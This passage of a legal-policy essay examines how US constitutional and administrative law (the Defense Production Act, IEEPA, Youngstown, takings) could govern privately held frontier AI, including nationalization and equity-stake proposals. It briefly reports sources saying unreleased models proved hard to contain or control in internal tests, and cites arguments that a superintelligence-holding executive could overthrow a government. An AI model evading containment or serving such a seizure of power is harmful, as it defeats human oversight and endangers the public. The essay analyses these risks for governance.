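# AGI and Constitutional Law: Governing a Technology Held by Private Companies and Foreign States

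## The question and the legal terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Private companies are trying to build it, most of them in the United States and some in China. Constitutional law determines who may use public power and what officials may not do with it. Administrative law sets similar rules for the agencies that carry out most of a government's daily work. Both developed to govern the state, and lawyers disagree about whether they can govern a technology that the state neither makes nor owns.

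Governments have mostly dealt with dangerous force by owning it or licensing it. The US government owns its nuclear warheads, and a utility that wants to run a reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The government does not own frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Congress has passed no law requiring them to get a license before they train a model. Officials do have older powers over exports and government purchasing, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over the limits of those powers. *Reconceptualizing Constitutionalism in the AI Run Algorithmic Society* (Avbelj, 2024) argues that AI has made conventional theories of constitutionalism obsolete because they put the state at the center, while transnational corporations own and produce AI. The theories do fit poorly with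 corporate ownership, but "obsolete" is too strong for the courtroom, where judges still decide AI disputes with the old doctrines.

The phrase "outside national control" covers two situations that call for different law. In the first, a private company at home holds the technology, and the legislature can tax, inspect or even buy the company, within constitutional limits. In the second, the holder is a company or government abroad. A country's statutes mostly don't apply there, which leaves trade restrictions, bargaining and, in the last resort, force. The same model can involve both situations, because anyone with enough computing power and a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. When a Chinese lab posts its weights online, a firm in Ohio can download and run the model, so the developer is abroad and the user is at home.

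### AGI and decisive capability

The definition of AGI given above is one of many, and the law has not settled on one. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) points out that lawyers need fixed definitions to establish and enforce rights and duties. But the meanings of "artificial", "general" and "intelligence" depend on one another, and psychologists do not agree on what general intelligence is even in people. Some definitions would be unworkable in a statute because no inspector could test whether a machine met them, such as the one Avbelj borrows about machines that are "conscious, sentient, and driven by emotion and self-awareness".

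Legislators have avoided the problem by setting thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, one of the 2025 laws in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". These thresholds are fairly easy to check, but as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it.

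A second term, *decisive capability*, is more useful for constitutional purposes. It means a technology strong enough to change what a state can do or prevent, in war, the economy or government. A model that excelled only at breaking into computer networks might be decisive without being general, while a general model that did ordinary office work at enormous cost might change very little. Doker expects whoever controls AGI to hold unparalleled power, provided they keep control of it, and cites the legal scholar Tobias Mahler's warning that once developers have deployed AGI without specific rules, the chance to shape its arrival is gone. On that argument, a statute that applied only once everyone agreed that AGI existed would start too late.

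### Who holds the technology in December 2026

A few US companies own the strongest AI models, and the best of these are unreleased. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The models have not yet reached the threshold AI leaders have long forecast, of far surpassing human intellect in virtually every field. The sources are anonymous, but in the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that its unreleased models are far more powerful. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a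 model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house. Much regulation applies only when a company sells or exports something, so it might not cover a model that its developer never releases.

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. The longer figure is probably more accurate, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing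 the race* gives the example of Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's own benchmarks but lost to Claude Fable 5. All of these models now have successors. Open-weight models presumably trail the models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released by more than any of the lags reported here.

Private companies also own most AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The United States hosted 75% of AI supercomputers. By Epoch AI's incomplete count of chips, five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

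Private spending on AI in the United States far exceeds federal spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to put more than $720 billion into capital investment in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon alone accounts for about $220 billion and Microsoft for about $170 billion (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). According to Stanford HAI, the US government awarded roughly $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private US investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, about fourteen times as much. The federal figure probably leaves out classified work, but classified spending would have to be very large to close the gap.

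Owning the chips and training the models are partly separate businesses. Epoch AI notes that the top labs do not use most of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow a lot within a few years. A government that wants leverage can therefore seek it from data center owners as well as developers.

Private companies have moved ahead of the state in AI mainly in the United States. In China, private AI investment was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but Quartz, summarizing the Stanford figures, says this significantly understates Chinese spending because government funds also invest. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or part-public AI supercomputers in China, compared with 41 in North America.

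### The American legal terms

*Separation of powers* means that Congress makes the laws and controls the money, the president carries out the laws, and the courts interpret them. A president who wanted to slow AI development by taxing data centers would have to ask Congress. President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that this wording gives no power to tax.

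Congress cannot write every technical rule itself, so it gives some of that power to agencies, which is called *delegation*. Under the nondelegation doctrine, it must also give them a principle to guide how they use the power. An act telling an agency to license models that could help someone kill thousands of people would very likely satisfy the doctrine. If the act instead let the agency regulate AI however it liked, it would invite a challenge, though the challenge might fail. The Supreme Court struck down two New Deal provisions in 1935 for lacking a guiding principle, but upheld nearly every delegation it reviewed in the decades after.

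Courts have recently given more force to the *major questions doctrine*, which requires agencies and presidents to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight. The doctrine would be a direct obstacle to an agency that based a licensing system for all frontier models on a vague phrase in a 1970s statute. It is uncertain how firmly the doctrine applies to national security. In the tariff case, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, and they wrote that it has no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute and thought the doctrine unnecessary. The 1977 act also lists powers to "block" and "prohibit" transactions involving foreign interests, so a president would have clearer statutory authority to stop a sale of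 model weights to a foreign buyer than to tax it.

Anyone harmed by an agency's decision can usually ask a court to check it, which is called *judicial review*. The main statute governing it is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Suppose the Commerce Department restricted a model because it could help people make nerve agents. The judge would check that the department had evidence and had reasoned from it, but would not rerun the department's tests.

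Until 2024, judges also deferred to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, a court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, and an agency's view may persuade them but doesn't bind them. They still defer to agencies on facts and policy, and where Congress has plainly given an agency discretion, they check that it stays within the limits Congress set.

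The government had argued that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. The majority replied that Congress expects courts to handle technical statutes, with the agency's experience to inform them. Justice Kagan, who dissented, had used AI at the oral argument as her example of a field where Congress would leave gaps and want experts to fill them. One such gap already exists over whether it is an "export" when a customer abroad uses a model that stays on American servers. A court can now decide that question without deferring to the Commerce Department.

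An agency that wants to bind a whole industry normally uses *notice-and-comment rulemaking*. It publishes a draft, takes public comments, responds to the serious ones and issues a final rule with its reasons. A rule requiring every frontier developer to report dangerous test results could easily take a year. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, their developers would by then have caught up with the models the drafters had in mind. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and agencies can skip the procedure for good cause. They usually don't need to follow it when issuing an order to a single company.

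The Fifth Amendment guarantees *due process*, which means that the government must give notice and a fair hearing when it deprives someone of liberty or property. If officials ordered OpenAI to shut down a model, the company could demand the reasons and a chance to respond, although in an emergency courts let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Users have no such claim against OpenAI when it closes their accounts, because under the *state action doctrine* most constitutional rights bind only governments. A government ban on publishing the model's weights would also raise the problem of *prior restraint*, a ban on speech in advance.

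The other protection concerns *takings*. The government may take private property for public use, but it must pay just compensation. Seizing a developer's weights would probably count as a taking, since the Supreme Court treated Monsanto's trade secrets as property in 1984. Nobody knows how a court would value the weights. Even if the government paid, it would still need legal authority to seize them. In 1952 the Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authorization from Congress.

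### Constitutions elsewhere

American constitutional rights mostly limit what the government may do to people. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the due process clause does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, by contrast, has held since 1975 that the right to life requires the state to protect people from harm by others. South Africa's constitution requires the state to "respect, protect, promote and fulfil" rights, and some of those rights bind private parties directly.

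A German who feared a catastrophic AI accident could therefore argue that parliament had violated the constitution by doing nothing. That claim would have almost no chance in the United States, and it would be hard to win in Germany too. In 1978, in a case about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, the German court held that parliament must make the basic decision on such a technology itself, and that citizens must accept some remote residual risk. In China, courts cannot strike down statutes, and the constitution has the state guide and supervise private business, so a developer there has little legal ground to resist an official order.

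### Five views

Lawyers and policy writers have reached five broad conclusions about how to govern AGI. Some hold that existing law is enough, and that courts and agencies can extend it to AI as they did to earlier technologies. Others think a decisive capability is too dangerous to leave in private hands and want the state to control it through licenses, close supervision or ownership. A third group fears the government more than the companies and wants firm limits on officials before they get new powers over AI. A fourth would put constitutional limits on AI companies, because they are gaining a kind of power over people that only governments used to have. A fifth believes that only international control can work, since a developer abroad can carry on regardless of what one country's law requires.

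## The view that existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough argue that a state can govern AI companies much as it governs banks or airlines, because these companies have to be located somewhere. Their engineers live within reach of some country's police, their money is in bank accounts that a court can freeze, and their data centers need a large and steady supply of electricity. Most of the world's big AI data centers are in the United States, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic. Judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar argument about the internet in 1996. He compared a course on cyberlaw to a course on "the law of the horse", and thought lawyers would do better to learn general legal rules and apply them to the internet.

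Congress has the constitutional power to regulate AGI. It may regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries, and courts have read that to cover almost any business with customers nationwide. It may also raise armies and pass the laws it needs to fight wars. Congress used these powers to create a federal railway regulator in 1887 and a radio licensing commission in 1927, and to put the materials for atomic bombs under government ownership in 1946, all without amending the Constitution. This history is good evidence that constitutional law can handle AGI. It is weaker evidence that existing statutes are enough, because in all three cases Congress had to pass a new one.

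Presidents have many old statutes they can use. In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* (2026), on the blog Notice & Comment, Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko counts roughly 150 emergency provisions and 54 active national emergencies. Only a handful of these provisions would give a president much power over an AI company.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. According to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the act's first title lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them first. An agency uses this power by attaching a priority rating to an order. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for computing time with Microsoft, the company would have to fill it before serving its commercial customers, and would pass the rating on to its own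 suppliers.

The president can issue the order without declaring an emergency and needs only to judge it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Levin (2025) told a House committee that Congress has broadened the definition of national defense over the years. Frontier AI would easily fit that definition.

Commerce Department rules limit rated orders. A supplier may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The second exception would seem to cover a model that its developer has never released, which is a problem for the government when the strongest models are unreleased. The department could rewrite the rule, but a court would then decide whether the new version matched the statute. It is harder to say whether a rated order can force a company to change its product, as the Pentagon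 threatened to make Anthropic do in 2026.

The president can also *allocate* materials, services and facilities, or decide who gets them. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Advanced AI chips might qualify, in which case a president could give military projects chips that would otherwise have gone to a private lab. A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would limit such control of the civilian market to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

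President Biden already used the act's information-gathering power in October 2023 to make AI developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. The statute ties such demands to administering the act, so a company could have argued that general safety reporting exceeded that power. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so no court decided the question.

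A third power covers purchases and investment. In *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, Harrell (2025) writes that the Defense Department's deal for a 15 percent stake in the mining company MP Materials appears to rest on this power. The statute doesn't mention buying shares, but Harrell thinks its wording is broad enough to allow it if the company agrees.

The act no longer lets the government seize a company's property. The 1950 version did, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the powers to set wages and prices, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts.

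The act is in force in early December 2026, but its current extension expires on December 11. Most of the act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, most recently in a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on September 2. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. If the act lapsed again, a president could not place a first rated contract with an AI lab until Congress acted. H.R. 7688 would extend the act by five years.

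Nobody knows how a hostile order would fare in court, because presidents have mostly used the act with companies that wanted the business, leaving almost no case law. They have used it for vaccines, baby formula and minerals, and in October 2026 the Trump administration used it for gasoline and diesel. In *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, Ward (2025), a Pentagon official, imagines defense contractors suing to stop a rush order before a war over Taiwan. He thinks the major questions doctrine would make their case strong enough to delay the order for months or years. The Supreme Court has applied that doctrine to a measure worth about $50 billion. Ward admits that a dollar threshold is an oversimplification, but the biggest technology companies plan to invest many times that sum in 2026, so an order that redirected much of the AI industry would easily exceed $50 billion.

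### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the 1977 law used to impose the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in 2026. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The declaration then allows the president to block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest.

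The statute may be most useful for AI because it lets the president prohibit the use of property in which foreigners have an interest, as well as its sale. If a fund from Abu Dhabi owned part of a data center in Texas, the president could try to stop a lab from training a model there. He would need to identify a foreign threat, such as a plan to steal the model. A fear that American engineers would lose control of their own model would not be enough, and he would have very little basis for acting against a lab with no foreign owners, partners or customers.

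Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the act. In 2020 federal courts relied on that exemption to block President Trump's order against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Someone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model could argue that the file is informational material too. The government would answer that a model is closer to a machine than to a book. No court has settled whether the exemption covers models.

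Ending an emergency is much harder than starting one. Congress originally planned to end emergencies by its own vote, without the president's approval, but the Supreme Court ruled that out in 1983. Congress now needs enough votes to override a veto if the president objects. The first IEEPA emergency, declared over the hostages in Iran, is still in effect after more than forty years.

### Foreign investment review

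A committee of federal agencies reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It can impose conditions, and the president can block the deal. If a Saudi fund wanted a large stake in Anthropic, the committee could insist that the model weights stay in the United States and that the fund's staff never see them. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, Harrell writes, the government got a "golden share" that gave it a say over moving jobs or headquarters.

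This power is part of the Defense Production Act but does not expire with the rest of it. It applies only to foreign transactions, so it gives the government no say over a lab that raises its money at home. A company that dislikes the conditions can also abandon the deal.

### Communications and military supply

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest American law comes to an internet off switch. In war or another national emergency, the president may close radio stations or take them over. He may do the same to wire communication facilities, which plausibly include the cables that carry the internet, only if he proclaims that a war or the threat of one exists. The government must pay just compensation for any facility it takes over.

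Franklin Roosevelt used the section's radio power after Pearl Harbor, but no president has used the section to shut down the internet. It would probably let the government cut an AI data center off from its customers. A lab could keep training models there unless a court accepted that the computers were themselves communications facilities.

The military draft law of 1948 still gives the president a less familiar power. If a manufacturer refuses a government order for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, the president may take possession of the plant. A model built only for the Pentagon might count as such an article, but one the public also uses almost certainly would not.

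### Truman and the steel mills

The leading case on what a president can do beyond what these statutes authorize arose from a planned steel strike. In the winter of 1951–52, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on wages. The union called a strike of 560,000 workers for April 9, 1952. Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so on April 8 he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. Their managers stayed and ran them for the government. Truman told Congress what he had done, and Congress neither approved the seizure nor stopped it.

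A 1947 labor law would have let Truman ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but he didn't use it because the union had already put off the strike for months. The Defense Production Act still let the government take property, but the government's lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman claimed instead that his general powers as president and commander in chief were enough. Ward treats the case as a ruling on the limits of the Defense Production Act, which isn't quite right, since Truman did not rely on the act.

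The companies sued, and a district judge ruled against the seizure. On June 2 the Supreme Court agreed, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found no basis for the seizure in either. Keeping labor disputes from stopping production, he wrote, was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". The workers then went on strike for 53 days and settled on essentially the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

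Black's rule is stricter than what most of the justices accepted. All five justices who joined him wrote their own opinions, and Louis Fisher's encyclopedia entry on the case points out that only Black and William O. Douglas insisted that a president must always have specific authority to seize property. The three dissenters thought the emergency justified Truman's seizure.

Later courts have relied most on the opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

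- When Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is "at its maximum".
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight". He has only his own constitutional powers, and the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- When the president goes against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't take away.

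Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group, because Congress had already laid down other procedures for getting supplies and handling strikes.

### An order to stop training

Suppose the president learns that a California lab is training a model its own testers cannot contain, and orders the lab to stop. Congress has passed a law that allows a 90-day halt when a named agency finds a serious risk of mass deaths, and the agency has made that finding. The president's legal authority is then at its strongest. The lab could still demand a hearing or argue that the order censors its research, but it could not claim that the president lacked authority, and it would probably lose.

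Without that law, the president is in the "zone of twilight" if Congress has been silent, and the limits of his power are uncertain. If the model was breaking into hospital networks that night, a judge might well leave the order in place for a few days. A court would probably strike down a halt of many months based on a forecast, since Truman lost even though the country was at war.

The president's position is even weaker if Congress has required a hearing before any halt and he skips it. The same could be true if Congress has debated and voted down a power to halt training. In 1947 Congress considered letting the government seize plants to settle strikes and decided against it, and the justices later counted that decision against Truman. A bill that died in committee would count for much less.

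In practice, a president who wanted to halt a lab's training would cite IEEPA or the Defense Production Act and claim that Congress had already authorized it. The Defense Production Act does not authorize an order to stop training, but a rated order that claimed all of the lab's chips for Pentagon work would have the same effect. A court might uphold the order if the Pentagon needed the computing time, but if the chips sat idle, the lab would have good evidence that the order was a pretext.

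### What the tariff ruling means for AI

*Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff case, is the best guide to how the current justices treat an old emergency statute that a president has put to a new use. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then raised the total tariff on most Chinese goods to as high as 145 percent. Several small businesses and twelve states sued. The majority at the U.S. Supreme Court found that none of the statute's nine verbs covered raising revenue. It also gave weight to the fact that no president had found a tariff power there in half a century. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three justices, quoted Jackson's observation in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

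The Court declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, and it did not change the powers to block and prohibit foreign dealings. A president who used IEEPA to stop the transfer of model weights to a foreign army would be using it much as earlier presidents did, but using it to license every large training run in the country would claim a power that no president had found in the act before. At least the three justices who applied the major questions doctrine would probably want clearer authorization from Congress for such licensing.

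When those three justices rejected an exception for foreign affairs, they relied heavily on the Constitution's grant of power over peacetime tariffs to Congress alone. They left open what the rule should be for other powers that touch on foreign affairs. Government lawyers would surely argue that AI is a contest with China and so falls under those other powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that such an argument has no limit, since technology policy, public health and carbon emissions all have an international side. The warning seems right for a purely domestic training run but has much less force for a sale to a foreign government.

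Chachko proposes a test that would replace much of the argument about what counts as "major". When a president uses a broad emergency statute in a new way, the judge should ask whether a narrower law normally covers the subject. If one does, the judge should presume that the president must follow it. Tariffs were an easy case because Congress had passed several tariff laws with caps and time limits. Congress has passed no law on training frontier models, so under Chachko's test a president would have more room to improvise on AI than on tariffs, and would lose some of that room once Congress passed a licensing statute.

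### Laws written for goods

The main objection to relying on these statutes is that Congress wrote them for physical goods and known suppliers. A rated order works for steel because a mill has a fixed capacity and a buyer can specify the tonnage and delivery date. Model weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing, so there is no shortage to allocate, and once a developer has posted the file online, there is no supplier to receive an order. IEEPA and foreign investment review depend on a foreign owner or a deal, but the most dangerous stage may come while a model is still inside the American company that built it. Officials have already had to improvise, using export law when the government acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

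The objection is strong for model weights but weaker for the chips, power and skilled staff needed to produce them. These inputs are scarce, and a few known companies control most of the chips. A government that acts before or during training can therefore still use laws designed for factories.

The usual reply is that Congress can amend the statutes, and often has. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations of the Defense Production Act since 1950. Congress once revised the act to designate energy as a strategic and critical material, and could do the same for computing power. Ward wants the Pentagon to tell Congress in advance which orders it would give in a crisis, so that Congress can write them into the act. That would cost almost nothing and remove much of the legal doubt.

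Radio is an encouraging precedent. In 1926 a federal court held that the commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not use a 1912 law to keep a station off a frequency he had not assigned to it. Stations began to interfere with each other's signals, and within about ten months Congress had passed a new radio law. Congress took longer to act on TikTok, passing a law aimed at the app only in 2024, after the courts had blocked the 2020 order. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, and President Trump then put off enforcing it for about a year.

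Chachko doubts that the current Congress will fix emergency law, given how polarized it is and how little it passes. Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse in 2025 despite the act's wide support and known expiry date, which supports that doubt. Amending the law to cover model weights would also be less useful if it came late, because Congress could not recall a file that thousands of people had already downloaded.

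## The view that the state must control the technology

Supporters of state control start from the state's monopoly on force. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber described the state as the body that successfully claims the sole legitimate use of physical force in its territory. Companies can still make weapons, as Lockheed Martin does with fighter jets, but the government decides who may buy them and when to use them. Supporters argue that if AI gives its holder power comparable to nuclear weapons, no state will leave such decisions to a company.

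The argument reached a wide audience in early 2026 through a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and declared the company a supply-chain risk. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published that March, the technology analyst Ben Thompson used a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If a private company had built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, Thompson wrote, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy it. He concluded that either Anthropic must leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy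 the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson admits that today's models do not rival the US military, so his argument depends on how powerful they become. It does not depend on democracy, since a dictator would have the same reason to act. He separately discusses the view of Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, that elected leaders rather than company executives should regulate the military. Luckey's argument gives the state a better claim to control the technology, though the claim weakens when officials ignore laws passed by elected legislators.

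The economics writer Noah Smith agrees with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argues that if a few executives controlled a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people, they would rule as warlords. He also argues that AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it. Americans may own a gun, he writes, but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working main gun. He is wrong about the tank, because federal law lets a private owner register the main gun as a "destructive device". If AI is more like the tank than the bomb, requiring a license might be enough.

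### Prediction and recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government could work with the labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing, without having to own them. As of December 2026, the leading labs are still separate companies, but his deadline has not passed.

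State control could be a bad idea even if the forecast is correct, since governments also seize things for bad reasons. But Aschenbrenner argues that state control is the least bad option. He thinks a private chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that startups cannot protect their models from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further on spying, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It also notes that a commission advising Congress has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The risk of theft is a good reason for the government to vet staff and guard data centers, which it could do without taking over the companies.

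Some writers on the left also want public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not hold it.

### Control without ownership

*Soft nationalization* means that the government gains increasing control over private companies without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will proceed this way. Officials would first require reports and tests, then demand a say over some training runs and releases, and later move some development into classified facilities. They would consider seizing a lab only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. The article cites the June 2026 executive order as an early step. The order rejected licensing but set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to a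 model up to 30 days before release.

Contracts need the least new law. The Pentagon can pay for early access or a special version of a model if Congress has appropriated the money and the company agrees. If the company refuses, officials can try to use the Defense Production Act, though there are legal doubts about doing so.

A lab can also agree to have officials work inside it. To station them there without the lab's consent, the government would need a statute that respects the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner turns them away, although it makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries. In 2021 it held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter the farms, but it said the government could still make inspections a condition of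 a license. Congress would therefore face the least legal risk if it licensed frontier developers and made accepting resident inspectors a condition of the license, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors.

Officials could demand the golden share in U.S. Steel because a foreign buyer needed their approval. An American lab with no foreign buyer would have to agree to issue such a share, unless Congress passed a law requiring it. With a golden share in Anthropic, an official could block a transfer of the company's model weights abroad while private shareholders kept the profits.

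China's government has less need to own AI labs, because it can already direct them through model registration, data rules, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". It argues that Beijing could easily compel a lab to cooperate, but that doing so might drive away the engineers and slow the work that made the lab valuable.

### Equity stakes

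President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. If a company gives up shares voluntarily, there is no taking, though officials still need legal authority to accept and hold them. A 5 percent stake would give the government money but very little control.

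Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create an AI sovereign wealth fund through a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, says the shares would give the public a direct ownership stake. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would oversee the fund, which would pay Americans a 5 percent annual dividend. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, and the government would take shares only in the AI part.

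The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the bill's "tax" is plainly a taking. If the label were enough, he writes, the government could take a house by calling it a tax payable in land-use rights. Somin's case is strong because the bill transfers control along with wealth. Even if a court accepted the label, it might find that this is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

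Somin thinks the government would have a better chance in court if it used subsidies or the threat of regulation to press companies to hand over shares, as he says Trump did with the chipmaker Intel. He still expects legal objections to this. The Cato Institute argues that Trump's stakes helped create the precedent that Sanders now wants to use.

Ownership also gives the government a reason to regulate the companies lightly. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suggest that AI companies might accept losing stock because they expect favorable policy worth even more in return. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax the companies' energy use and have the government build public AI models. Their worry about favorable policy applies to safety too, since an order to stop a training run would also reduce the value of the government's shares.

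### What Anthropic would cost

The government could avoid the constitutional problem by paying for what it took. Courts usually measure *just compensation* by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. Because this measure is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, the Pentagon's need for a model to win a war would not increase what the government owed Anthropic's shareholders.

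Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, which gives a market price to start from. On December 3 they stood at $122.14, valuing the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). This is consistent with the terms of the share sale, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the offer price of $83 implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, or roughly 18 billion shares.

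The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, so buying Anthropic would take about 42 percent of a year's revenue. OpenAI has no public share price, but EconoTimes reports that its latest private valuation target is $1.25 trillion. Together, the two companies would cost about $3.45 trillion, or two-thirds of a year's revenue.

The government would probably borrow the money. At 4 percent, interest on $2.2 trillion would be $88 billion a year, and the government would own a company with its own revenue. The price is very high but not impossible for a country that believed its survival was at stake, though the purchase would be much harder to justify as a precaution.

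A company's share price might collapse once officials announced a plan to take it over. Courts generally ignore changes in value that come from the taking itself, so the government could not threaten a company and then pay the lower price. The case would be harder if an export ban had already cut Anthropic's sales for separate and lawful reasons, because the shareholders and the government would dispute whether the takeover plan or the ban had caused the fall.

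A company in financial trouble would be much cheaper to nationalize. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes that the government turn the two companies into national labs if investors abandon them. The rescue of the insurer AIG in 2008 suggests how little the owners might get. The government demanded almost 80 percent of AIG in return for an emergency loan. A federal judge later ruled that the government had no authority to take the shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017 because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim. Judging by its share price, Anthropic is a long way from needing such a rescue.

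### Taking the weights

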